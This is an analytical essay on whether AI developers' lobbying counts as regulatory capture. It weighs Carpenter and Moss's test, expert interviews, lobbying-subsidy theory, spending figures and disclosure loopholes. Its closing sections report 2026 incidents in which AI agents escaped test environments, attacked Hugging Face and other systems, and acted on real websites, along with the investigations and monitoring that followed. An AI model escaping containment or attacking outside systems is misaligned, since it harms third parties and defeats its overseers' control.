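Almost every rule leaves somebody better off, so a critic who looks for a beneficiary will find one. The economist Roger Noll warned that this could make the theory a tautology. Stigler encouraged the mistake by advising researchers to deduce a law's intended effects from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss propose a stricter, three-step test.

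Anyone who alleges regulatory capture first has to say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that an opponent could show the claim to be wrong. "AI should be safe" is too vague to test, but people can use evidence to argue for or against the claim that outside audits of the largest models would prevent enough harm to justify their cost.

Next, the accuser has to show that policy moved away from that standard and towards what the industry wanted. A law that would have been weak anyway doesn't show this, so the accuser needs a baseline, such as an earlier draft of the bill or the law that legislators would probably have passed without the lobbying.

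Finally, the accuser has to show that the industry acted to cause the shift, and that its action plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. A motive is not enough, because firms nearly always have one. A letter asking for a clause to be removed, followed by its removal, is much better evidence, but a governor's objections or a shortage of votes could also explain the change.

A radio case shows how skipping the last step can mislead a critic. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which left less room for new stations. Economists later treated this as a classic case of capture by existing broadcasters. Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* summarises what Moss and the researcher Jonathan Decker found when they went back to the records. Engineers feared interference from new channels, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become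 obsolete, and amateurs did not want to give up frequencies. Broadcasters were divided, and some of them were the strongest supporters of expansion.

A regulator's closeness to industry can also be mistaken for the cause of its decisions. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, officials at the US Minerals Management Service had taken bribes and excessive gifts. The political scientist Christopher Carrigan nevertheless concluded that the agency put energy production first largely because voters and their elected representatives wanted it to. A legislator may likewise oppose strict AI rules because constituents want investment or out of fear of falling behind China. Developers may have encouraged those views, but anyone alleging capture has to show that they did.

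The political scientist Nolan McCarty showed with a mathematical model that, when an issue is complex, a regulator who sincerely pursues the public interest may still make decisions that favour industry, because only the industry has the information the regulator needs. The result can be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. Wallach objects that the model assumes firms fully understand the social costs of what they do. This objection is particularly relevant to AI because developers are uncertain about their own systems.

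Few accusations of capture would pass the full test. Carpenter and Moss say the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines until Congress abolished it, probably comes closest, but they admit that even there the proof is "elusive". They accept that their test may miss some real capture because they think false accusations are the more common error. That is a large concession when an industry is new and lobbies partly in private. A critic who can establish the first two steps and has suggestive evidence for the third has reason to suspect capture and to call for better safeguards, but not to declare that capture has occurred.

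### Whose public interest?

Wallach, a political scientist then at the Brookings Institution, doubts that the concept of regulatory capture is worth rescuing. Any charge of capture depends on a view of the public interest, about which people reasonably disagree. In his view, the charge hides that disagreement. Critics who call an agency captured no longer have to explain why its policy is bad, because anyone who defends the policy looks like a tool of industry. He also faults a study of US transport rules that inferred capture from business's consistent influence over the outcome. He notes that the data would look the same if business had simply made better arguments.

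The test Carpenter and Moss propose partly answers this objection. Critics who follow it must begin by stating their view of the public interest, which opponents can then attack, and they cannot use the word "capture" in place of an argument about the policy. They can at least sometimes distinguish better arguments from undue influence by checking whether officials heard from the other side and whether the industry's factual claims were true. But Wallach is right that accusers often skip these steps, and he finds the same omission even in some chapters of Carpenter and Moss's own book.

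Disagreement about the public interest is especially wide in AI policy. When Kevin Wei of the RAND research institute and colleagues asked experts what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, the experts named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. The other goals included innovation, privacy, fairness and legal certainty, some of which can conflict. A critic who values safety may think the loss of audits clearly harms the public interest, while someone who puts innovation first may think it helps. The concept of capture can't be used to settle that dispute, but a critic can make the accusation conditional by saying that a change is capture if preventing catastrophic harm is the right goal.

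### How AI researchers use the term

Those interviews come from *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. Wei spoke to staff from Congress, academia, think tanks and a philanthropic foundation in January and February 2024. Most worked in the United States, and the team did not approach anyone then employed by a company that develops general-purpose AI. Like Carpenter and Moss, the team counted a case as regulatory capture only if industry influence produced a policy outcome against the public interest.

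The experts worried mainly about the content of rules. Most feared weak regulation or none, and gave examples such as exemptions for particular companies and duties that fall on the businesses using a model instead of its developer. They said less about enforcement, probably because no government they discussed was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. They therefore found it natural to use the term "regulatory capture" for an industry whose rules were still unwritten.

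Wei and colleagues also counted the channels of influence that experts considered important:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would help China win an AI race; promoting voluntary practices as a model for law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, lobbying through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for research; supplying the computing power that it needs |
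| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models and training data; publicising favourable uses |
| Status | 7 | Relying on the prestige of executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsoring articles and events |

Donations and gifts came up in only four interviews, and procedural obstruction in one. The interviewer showed people a list of channels before asking which mattered, so the counts may partly reflect the list. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before most of the legislative fight over SB 1047. The study gives an informed account of how influence works, from people who had seen some of it, but it cannot measure how much influence there is. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against drawing that conclusion.

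Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much less cautious and urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies", and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers in a private discussion forum had shared 25 of these, and the team selected the other 75 from about 24,600 Reuters search results on AI policy in the US, the EU and the UK. The articles dated from three periods around the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act.

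Two members of the team read each article separately and recorded the mechanisms they saw. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44 and had none in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and either reached a consensus or dropped the label. This left 249 instances across 89 of the 100 articles. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and "elusion of law", which means breaking existing laws or reading them in a self-serving way. The team also recorded the arguments against regulation. The claim that it stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15.

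The total is a poor measure of how far capture has gone, and Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure its extent or causes. Their counts depend heavily on which articles they chose. Lobbying appears in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of those from Reuters. The initial disagreement between readers suggests that the categories are hard to apply. Many of the instances would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test. A company that breaks a privacy law has not turned the law away from the public interest, and an executive who exaggerates what a model can do may be trying to influence investors rather than regulators. The study is most useful as a catalogue of tactics that other researchers could connect to specific rule changes.

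### Too weak or too strict?

People who accuse AI developers of regulatory capture may mean that developers weaken the rules, or that they ask for strict rules that smaller rivals cannot meet. Wei and colleagues report that most commentators on AI mean the second, which is closer to Stigler's theory. Stigler proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted a new major airline since 1938.

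An industry can even welcome a regulator it once fought. In the 2000s the cigarette maker Philip Morris lobbied for regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Wallach finds it easy to believe that the company mainly wanted a market in which no upstart could compete.

In AI, the accusation became prominent after May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. A licensing agency could protect the public, but it could also delay a start-up for months and make it difficult to release a model openly, since a developer cannot control what others do with a model they have downloaded. Some of the accusers had interests of their own. Wei and colleagues mention the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was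 releasing its models openly. Neither their self-interest nor Altman's determines whether the accusation is true.

Only three of the experts Wei interviewed raised the possibility that developers were using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said that developers had little to protect because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, a reason that is much weaker now. The other, an economist, argued that the cost of complying with a rule would hardly stop a company that could pay for "billion-dollar training runs". The economist's argument is persuasive for disclosure duties, but less so for a licence that an agency can refuse.

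The laws that states have passed so far do not look like barriers to entry, since most of SB 53's duties do not apply to smaller developers. This fits Stigler's observation that politics tends to favour an industry's smaller firms. When the government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received a quota equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest received 3.8%.

A milder version of the accusation is more plausible. A former congressional staffer told Wei that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. SB 53 copied existing practice on safety frameworks, although it probably places only a modest burden on a rival of similar size.

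The complaint that developers weaken rules has better support. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and believe it is now considerably more common than the older kind. A company that pollutes or sells a risky product usually wants fewer rules. Similarly, the political scientist Steven Vogel argues, according to ProMarket, that Stigler's theory leaves out captured regulators intent on deregulating.

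Regulators used preemption to weaken rules before AI. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised, which Carpenter and Moss present as an example of corrosion. The comparison is imperfect because the AI proposals would go through Congress. Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation by elected politicians is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, since voters can remove the politicians. Their point is weaker when few voters know about a clause, but it still means that anyone alleging capture needs more evidence when the target is a statute than when it is an agency that quietly abandons its duties.

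A developer could also pursue both aims by supporting a light federal law that matches its own practice and overrides stricter state laws. Anyone who accuses a developer of capture should say which harm they mean, because the evidence differs. They would need to find firms that a rule keeps out of the market or burdens unfairly to show that it shuts out rivals, and identify the protection the public has lost to show that lobbying has weakened it.

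### Redesigning agencies and rule-making

Stigler's followers usually concluded that the remedy for capture was deregulation, and some writers on AI reason similarly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the risk of capture to argue against a central AI regulator, and adds that professions threatened by AI, such as law and medicine, might use one to protect themselves. This is a serious argument against a licensing agency, but if developers aim to weaken rules, abolishing the rules gives them what they wanted. Carpenter and Moss suggest that the answer to strong corrosive capture may be to replace the whole system with one that works.

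Most of their other proposals would make an agency less dependent on the industry. An AI regulator needs staff who can evaluate a model without relying on its developer, and McCarty recommends giving them training and career paths outside the industry. Wei and colleagues suggest fully funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and one of their experts called for public investment in AI infrastructure, which could let universities check developers' claims without relying on the developers' computers. An agency can also appoint an internal devil's advocate.

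The source of an agency's money matters too. Carpenter studied the FDA's reliance on fees from drug companies and suspected that it had given the industry a larger say in how the agency reviews drugs, making reviews hurried and lax. New York's charge on large frontier developers spares taxpayers the expense of supervision and can give the developers' supervisor a steady income, but legislators should make sure that developers cannot bargain over the amount.

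Economists have also proposed dividing power between several regulators, so that an industry would have to win over all of them. Moss and Carpenter doubt that this works in very complex fields. If only a few people in government can interpret a safety test, splitting them among three agencies may leave each agency more dependent on the developers.

Other safeguards apply to how agencies write rules. US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, which lets consumer groups, state officials and journalists see what is happening. Developers can send more and better-informed comments than anyone else, so some reformers would fund a consumer representative to take part. Courts can strike down a rule that lacks a sound basis. The White House office that reviews major regulations could also review agencies' failures to act, which would help expose corrosive capture. Wei's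 experts generally doubted that disclosure alone would curb industry influence much.

Nearly all of these safeguards apply to agencies. They would do more for New York, whose financial regulator can write detailed rules, than for California, where lawmakers kept that power. A legislature does not have to invite public comment on an amendment, and American courts do not strike down a statute merely because it is too weak. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that once a statute favours an industry, an agency will find it extremely hard to move policy back towards the public interest. A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei that the period before anyone drafts a bill may matter most, because it determines what the law will look like.

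Reform aimed at statutory capture would therefore start with the legislature. Legislators need to consult more widely before committees negotiate, and they need their own technical advisers. Wei and colleagues found that companies have paid for some technical posts in the US government. The companies may do so because badly designed rules hurt everyone, but a former congressional staffer observed that such expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to choose the strictest forms of regulation. If the public paid for these posts, legislators would have less reason to wonder whose interests the advice served.

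## The case that it is ordinary lobbying and neither kind of capture

Legislators without their own AI experts still have to decide where to set a computing threshold and how quickly a company must report an incident. Developers know a good deal about both questions, and people who defend their lobbying see nothing wrong with legislators asking them for advice. On this view, a developer that sends a committee its objections to a bill is doing what banks and teachers' unions do. Lobbying is lawful, companies have to disclose part of it, and other groups lobby against the developers. Legislators still make the decision and can ignore the advice.

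*Corporate Influence in Competition Policymaking*, an OECD background note on competition law (Kaur and May, 2025), offers a general defence of industry participation. It says that corporations have "legitimate interests in shaping the rules that govern markets". Companies can tell officials how a rule would work in practice, and they learn what the government is trying to achieve. Constitutional protections for speech often cover companies too. Some private meetings are necessary because a firm may share sensitive data only in confidence. In AI, that could include a security flaw in an unreleased model.

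A developer may also take part in rule-making without controlling it, for example by commenting on every clause of a bill and losing on most of them. Dávid-Barrett (2023) points out in *State capture and development* that defining state capture as "improper" influence implies that firms could have influenced the law properly, through legitimate lobbying.

### The developers' reasons

Developers describe their policy work as a public service. OpenAI defines its direct lobbying as "providing policymakers with insight into AI and its societal impacts". In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) says five principles shape its part in public policy, including resisting AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few".

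In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Explaining the gift, it wrote that AI companies have a responsibility to serve the public good and that effective governance means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It denied trying to hold back smaller developers, saying it wants transparency rules to apply only to companies with the most powerful models.

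These statements are weak evidence of motive, because a company that lobbied purely for profit would publish similar ones. A company's support for a rule that would burden it is more informative. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reports that OpenAI has endorsed Illinois's approach to regulating AI, which adds mandatory third-party audits to duties like those in California and New York. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a critic of OpenAI, was pleasantly surprised. California's lawmakers had removed independent audits from SB 53 to satisfy the bill's opponents, so OpenAI's position in Illinois is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers always want weaker rules.

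A less generous explanation is that OpenAI might accept audits to get a law that it would be happy to see other states copy. With Congress deadlocked, the company's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, is trying to set national policy through a state-by-state campaign that he calls "reverse federalism".

### Lobbying as a subsidy

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. If they worked by changing legislators' minds with money or slanted information, as much of the suspicion of lobbying assumes, they should concentrate on the undecided. The evidence that groups buy votes is also mixed. One study of American farm bills implied that farm groups had bought votes for an extra $180 in campaign contributions in 1985 and $130 in 1990, amounts small enough to cast doubt on that interpretation.

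Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain these facts by legislators' shortage of time and staff, which keeps them from working on every issue they care about. A lobbyist who specialises in one issue can supply analysis, draft an amendment, write a speech or tell the legislator which colleagues are wavering. This help lets allied legislators do more of what they already wanted to do. It also explains why legislators welcome public interest groups that have no campaign money.

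Applied to AI, their model has an office divide its effort between progress on AI, *A*, and progress on everything else, *O*. It tries to maximise

*U* = (*O*^ρ + (*wA*)^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where *w* is the weight that the legislator gives to AI. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how readily the legislator will give up progress on one for progress on the other.

Suppose an office has 100 hours and would spend 20 of them on AI. A lobbyist then does 10 hours of AI work for it, regardless of how much the office does itself. The office now acts as if it had 110 hours and keeps the same proportions, so AI gets 22 hours and everything else gets 88. In effect, 8 of the lobbyist's 10 hours have gone to other causes. An office that already spent 60 of its 100 hours on AI would have put 6 of the 10 extra hours into AI, which is why lobbyists prefer their strongest allies.

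Hall and Deardorff think lobbying usually works more like a matching grant, in which the lobbyist does more as the office does more. An offer to help with an amendment is useless unless a staff member works on it too, so the office has a reason to move its own time to AI. If σ is 2, the same 10 hours from the lobbyist raise the total work on AI to about 36 hours and cut the work on everything else to about 74. With a lower σ, the other issues lose less and may gain.

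The theory makes some accusations of capture harder to sustain. If a legislator who has met OpenAI's lobbyists ten times votes as OpenAI wished, the meetings may show only that the lobbyists chose someone who already agreed with them. Hall and Deardorff describe what lobbyists give legislators as "grants, not bribes", so the legislator has not sold anything either.

But lobbying can still do harm under this theory. Legislators shape a bill mostly by working on it, in committee and in private negotiations, and a subsidised ally can do more of that work. A developer's help might therefore be why an audit clause disappeared, even if every legislator involved had always disliked audits. Researchers who look only for changed votes will miss this effect. This effect could also meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement that the industry's own action helped to cause the shift in policy. The subsidy theory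 is therefore a much weaker reply to a charge of regulatory capture than to a charge of bribery, which it rebuts well.

Hall and Deardorff themselves conclude that lobbying makes representation less equal even when no representative has done anything dishonest. Lobbyists let legislators do more for their constituents, but mainly for the interests that can pay for professional lobbying, and in Washington those are mostly business groups. When a staff member drops another task to work with a lobbyist, someone else's problem goes unattended, and neither that person nor the legislator is likely to know.

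They accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds. They expect this when a legislator has only weak views on an issue, a public vote is likely to decide it, and the result is in doubt, which they consider an uncommon combination. Hall and Miler have extended the subsidy model to legislators who challenge agencies' decisions. A developer could likewise help a sympathetic legislator challenge a rule proposed by New York's financial regulator.

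### Influence in the World Bank's scheme

Defenders of the companies can also cite Hellman and colleagues, who classed shaping laws without paying officials as influence rather than capture, and wanted to encourage the more legitimate forms of influence.

That encouragement does not cover all unpaid influence, because the influential firms in the 1999 survey also seemed to gain at the expense of others. Hellman and Kaufmann describe capture economies as places where powerful firms monopolised political influence and collective interests did little to check them. Their scheme therefore supports the defence of AI lobbying only if other groups have a real chance to be heard.

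### Policy capture

In *Preventing Policy Capture*, the OECD uses the term "policy capture" for cases where policy is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and serves one particular interest instead. Policy capture need not involve bribery, so a critic can use the term to say that lobbying has become harmful without alleging that lobbyists have corrupted officials or taken control of the state.

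The OECD's definition of policy capture closely follows Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture, but it covers any public policy and any special interest. If developers repeatedly turned energy or copyright policy to their advantage, "policy capture" would fit better than "regulatory capture", because those policies do not mainly regulate AI. The OECD's short definition also leaves out the industry's intent. For a dispute over a safety statute such as SB 53, the two definitions will usually lead to the same conclusion, and Carpenter and Moss's stricter test is more useful.

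Policy capture is a middle term in another way, since the OECD's remedies for it still let companies take part. The OECD recommends hearing from groups with opposing interests, making information public, holding decision-makers to account, and adopting integrity rules inside public bodies. Kaur and May likewise place corporate engagement on a continuum from constructive advice to manipulation. They suggest judging it mainly by the process, because nobody can observe what the policy would have been without undue influence. Officials can ask whether a company has disclosed the research it funds, whether its evidence is misleading, whether independent scientists have examined its claims, and whether consumers and small firms have equal access.

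They do not think any single framework will settle every case. A company may use aggressive tactics to support a policy that benefits the public, or disclose everything and still get a policy that mostly benefits itself.

### Is lawful, contested advice harmless?

Defenders of AI lobbying often stress that it is legal. Kaufmann and Vicente's idea of legal corruption weakens this argument, because those who benefit from a practice may have helped legalise it. Hellman and Kaufmann add that countries may later need to prohibit what they once allowed.

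Frontier developers are not the most obvious target for this objection, because they benefit from a permissive system that they did not create. The Supreme Court struck down limits on independent election spending by companies before most of today's leading developers existed. The objection would apply to them much more strongly if they lobbied against limits on campaign spending or against stricter disclosure. Even so, the fact that their conduct is lawful does not show whether the resulting rules serve the public.

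The claim that other interests contest the lobbying has good support. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). On the other side, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). One figure is planned spending and the other is money raised, but together they show that each side faces a funded opponent.

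Still, AI money is on both sides. Anthropic's support for Public First Action reached $40 million in July, although Anthropic (2026) says the group cannot use its donations to influence elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has supported the super PAC Leading the Future. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that the company itself has given nothing to any super PAC, but Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that a representative of Leading the Future had listed OpenAI as a corporate funder. When developers and their executives pay for much of the campaigning, positions that none of them holds, such as a long pause in training larger models, may be neglected.

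The subsidy theory raises the further problem that if each side mostly helps its own allies, many legislators will hear detailed arguments from only one side, however evenly matched the two sides are overall. Public campaigns can reach legislators who are not already allies. In Hall and Deardorff's example, parents learn that air pollution worsens their children's asthma. Their concern may make a legislator who supports clean-air rules work harder, push an undecided one into support, and make an opponent less active. Super PACs could have similar effects on AI policy, on a far larger scale than the small contributions Hall and Deardorff discuss. Hall and Deardorff wrote before super PACs existed, so their doubts about the power of campaign money do not apply to a $125 million fund.

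Expertise is the most persuasive reason to let developers take part, and also the easiest to abuse. Kaur and May recall that tobacco companies delayed regulation by paying seemingly independent scientists to call for "more research". An internal document described doubt as "our product". Hall and Deardorff, however, argue that lobbyists have little reason to deceive an ally and that a reputation for lying can end a lobbyist's career. These restraints work only if the ally wants the same thing as the lobbyist and can detect a lie. A legislator may share a developer's wish for more AI investment and still want to know that audits would not reduce it. If the developer exaggerates the cost of audits, few people outside the industry can correct the figure, and the legislator may repeat it in good faith to undecided colleagues.

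Accurate advice can also mislead by being incomplete. If a committee asks developers what a rule would cost but asks nobody what harm it would prevent, it will get an accurate answer about the cost but won't be able to weigh that cost against the benefit.

### Evidence that would decide the matter

Documents from a committee's negotiations would be more useful than a count of meetings. The case that this is ordinary lobbying would be stronger if they showed that staff had checked developers' claims with independent experts, heard from opponents before agreeing to amendments, and refused requests that the evidence did not support. It would also help if the companies had made the same arguments in private as in public.

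The case would be much weaker if developers had withheld test results that contradicted their advice, or had secretly funded experts who presented themselves as independent. A private reward to an official would defeat it. A long series of amendments that favoured developers and rested on unchecked claims might also defeat it, even if every contact was lawful.

A legislator who opposed audits long before meeting a developer is a harder case. The legislator's record would rule out persuasion, but investigators would still need to know who drafted the amendment, how much work the developer's staff did on it, and whether supporters of audits had similar help.

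## Is the lobbying aimed at making rules or at their enforcement?

A company can gain a great deal by getting legislators to drop an audit clause from a bill, but also by persuading a regulator to close an investigation after a law has passed. The World Bank's researchers put influence over rules and influence over their implementation in separate categories, so the right description of frontier developers' lobbying depends partly on which they are trying to influence.

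The best evidence comes from the United States, where companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter their total spending and the issues they raised. AI developers list many bills in these reports and hardly mention enforcement. But the disclosure law exempts most contacts about enforcement, so the reports might look much the same if companies were also lobbying hard over investigations.

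### The money

Meta and Google spend the most on lobbying. The first-quarter figures below come from the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of large technology companies, which drew them from research by the advocacy group Issue One. The second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

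| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google (first quarter: its parent, Alphabet) | $4.1 million | $3.57 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than any other Big Tech firm, as Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

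These totals depend on what the researcher counts. According to Quiver Quantitative, a site that republishes the filings, a single Google company reported $2.86 million for the first quarter, whereas the figure for Alphabet is $4.1 million. The figures are good enough to show that spending is rising, but small differences between companies mean little.

Meta's and Google's totals are also a poor measure of their lobbying on AI. In the first quarter, Meta lobbied on encryption and cross-border data flows as well, and both companies lobbied on children's online safety, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Companies do not have to break down their spending by issue, so outsiders cannot work out how much of Meta's $5.99 million went on AI. *Generative Influence* (2026), by the consumer group Public Citizen, instead uses five years of filings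 to count the lobbyists who reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. This count does not show how much time they spent on each subject.

Growth in lobbying spending at the younger companies is more informative because AI is their main business. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* for the last quarter of 2025 gives a total of $890,000, about 25% less than the company spent in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

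In Brussels, companies declare an annual lobbying budget in the EU's transparency register. In October 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added up these declarations and found a total of €151 million a year for the whole digital industry, including €10 million from Meta. The register has the same weakness as the American filings because a company declares one budget for everything from advertising rules to the AI Act.

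AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and similar groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That is almost five times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent on federal lobbying since 2024. Donors trying to change who sits in Congress mostly want to affect future laws. But most states also elect their attorney general, so campaign money can in principle affect enforcement too.

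### Sorting the issues

The lists of issues give a better idea of what companies want than the totals do. The table sorts the issues in Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* for each of the first two quarters of 2026 and in the first 14 entries of Google's first-quarter filing. Each issue counts once, even if the company repeated it under several headings.

| Filing | Bills and budgets | Agency rules | Procurement | General topics | Enforcement cases |
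|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first quarter | 5 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Anthropic, second quarter | 15 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Google, first quarter (first 14 issues) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Anthropic listed 17 specific issues in the second quarter, of which 15 were bills or budget items. Eight of those 15 concern defence, intelligence or exports of AI technology, and three concern jobs. None of the 15 has a title that suggests a federal version of SB 53. These counts don't measure how much work went into each entry, since a company lists a bill whether its lobbyists mentioned it once or spent the whole quarter on it.

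The most important lobbying may be reported only under general topics. The House draft that would preempt state AI laws had no bill number when it came out in June 2026, so if Anthropic lobbied on it that month, it would most naturally have reported the work under "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards". Another entry, "Artificial Intelligence Oversight", was new in the second quarter and could refer to a bill, a hearing or an inquiry into the company itself.

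OpenAI's filings are even harder to sort. In the first quarter of 2026 the company listed AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy, according to Revolving Door Project's *Sam Altman*, a critical profile of the company's chief executive. According to the same profile, OpenAI backed and collaborated on an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government up to 30 days to test a model for cybersecurity risks before releasing it. Helping to design such a scheme is clearly part of making the rules, but OpenAI's list of topics is too broad to show that it was doing so.

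Some entries are hard to assign to one stage. The only agency rule on Anthropic's list is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 to limit exports of advanced chips. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. A company that discusses the rule with the department may therefore be talking about enforcement, a replacement, or both.

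Rule-making and implementation are also hard to separate in procurement. In the first quarter Anthropic lobbied on supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", the subjects at the centre of its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models. A decision about one supplier's contract is implementation, but Anthropic also listed the military's acceptable use policy under the annual defence bill, so it was apparently trying to settle a contract dispute through legislation. Companies can pursue a dispute at whichever stage suits them, and a law that settled this one would bind future officials as well as current ones.

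Antitrust lobbying is even harder to classify. Gold reports that AI labs lobbied on the subject in the third quarter. A developer might want Congress to let competitors cooperate on safety, which would mean a new rule, or it might want lenient enforcement of the existing rules.

### What companies may leave out

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies to report contacts with senior officials about legislation, regulations, executive orders and the running of federal programmes, so it covers implementation. But it excludes communications with an agency about a "criminal or civil law enforcement inquiry, investigation, or proceeding" that the agency is responsible for, and anything a company hands over under subpoena.

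Suppose the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, investigates a developer. The developer's lawyers could meet the commissioners ten times to argue for dropping the case, and none of it would count as lobbying. If the same lawyers asked a senator or a White House official to intervene, the contact could count, because neither is responsible for the case. Lobbying filings can therefore reveal political pressure on an investigation, though a company might describe it only as "oversight".

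The exemption has a reasonable purpose, since a company under investigation has a right to defend itself and the public has an interest in keeping some inquiries confidential. But it makes the zeros in the last column of the table nearly meaningless for comparing stages. The EU register also excludes what a company submits as a party to a legal or administrative procedure.

The Act also leaves out some rule-making work, such as testimony before a congressional committee and written comments in a public proceeding. Researchers can look up most of that work because it is public, but they usually learn about negotiations with an investigator only if the case reaches court.

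The federal filings do not cover state lobbying on either the making of rules or their enforcement, such as what developers said to California legislators about SB 53 or what they later said to the state's attorney general. A company may also arrange its reporting to leave people out. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* describes how Google moved its lobbying into a subsidiary, which kept lobbying by the parent company's executives out of its reports. William Luneburg, a law professor who co-edited a manual on lobbying law, called this a "shell game", while Google described it as "a technical change" that complied fully with the law.

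### Little to enforce until 2026

Even perfect disclosure would have shown little lobbying over the enforcement of AI laws before 2026, because there was hardly anything to enforce. Public Citizen wrote in February 2026 that Congress had not regulated AI "in any meaningful way". SB 53 had just taken effect, New York's law did not yet apply, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

Companies that bargained over bills in 2024 and 2025 were therefore lobbying where decisions were being made. This does not show that they preferred changing laws to evading them. A tobacco company, regulated for decades, can choose between the two, but an AI developer in 2024 mostly could not.

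General laws did apply to AI developers. The FTC opened an inquiry into OpenAI in 2023, and Italy's privacy regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT the same year. Google and Meta had been fighting antitrust and privacy cases for much longer. Their lawyers and lobbyists know how to deal with enforcement agencies and may well use the same skills on AI rules.

The Tech Oversight Project alleges that the Trump administration dropped or settled investigations of large technology companies that had spent heavily on politics. Influence of this kind would not appear in lobbying filings. To support a charge of capture, though, someone would have to show that the agencies had cases worth pursuing and that the companies' efforts caused the decisions, since new administrations often abandon their predecessors' cases for other reasons.

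### The investigations of 2026

Enforcement became a serious concern for developers after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, the Office of the Alabama Attorney General (2026) used the state's consumer protection law to subpoena OpenAI for documents about the intrusion. California then issued its own subpoena and filed a lawsuit.

The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

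In Europe, the enforcement powers the Commission gained in August also let it evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations, possibly that month, of both companies, which had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

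OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) for its most capable models. After finding that its own models had taken unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These measures reduce a risk, and a company can also point to them if it is investigated.

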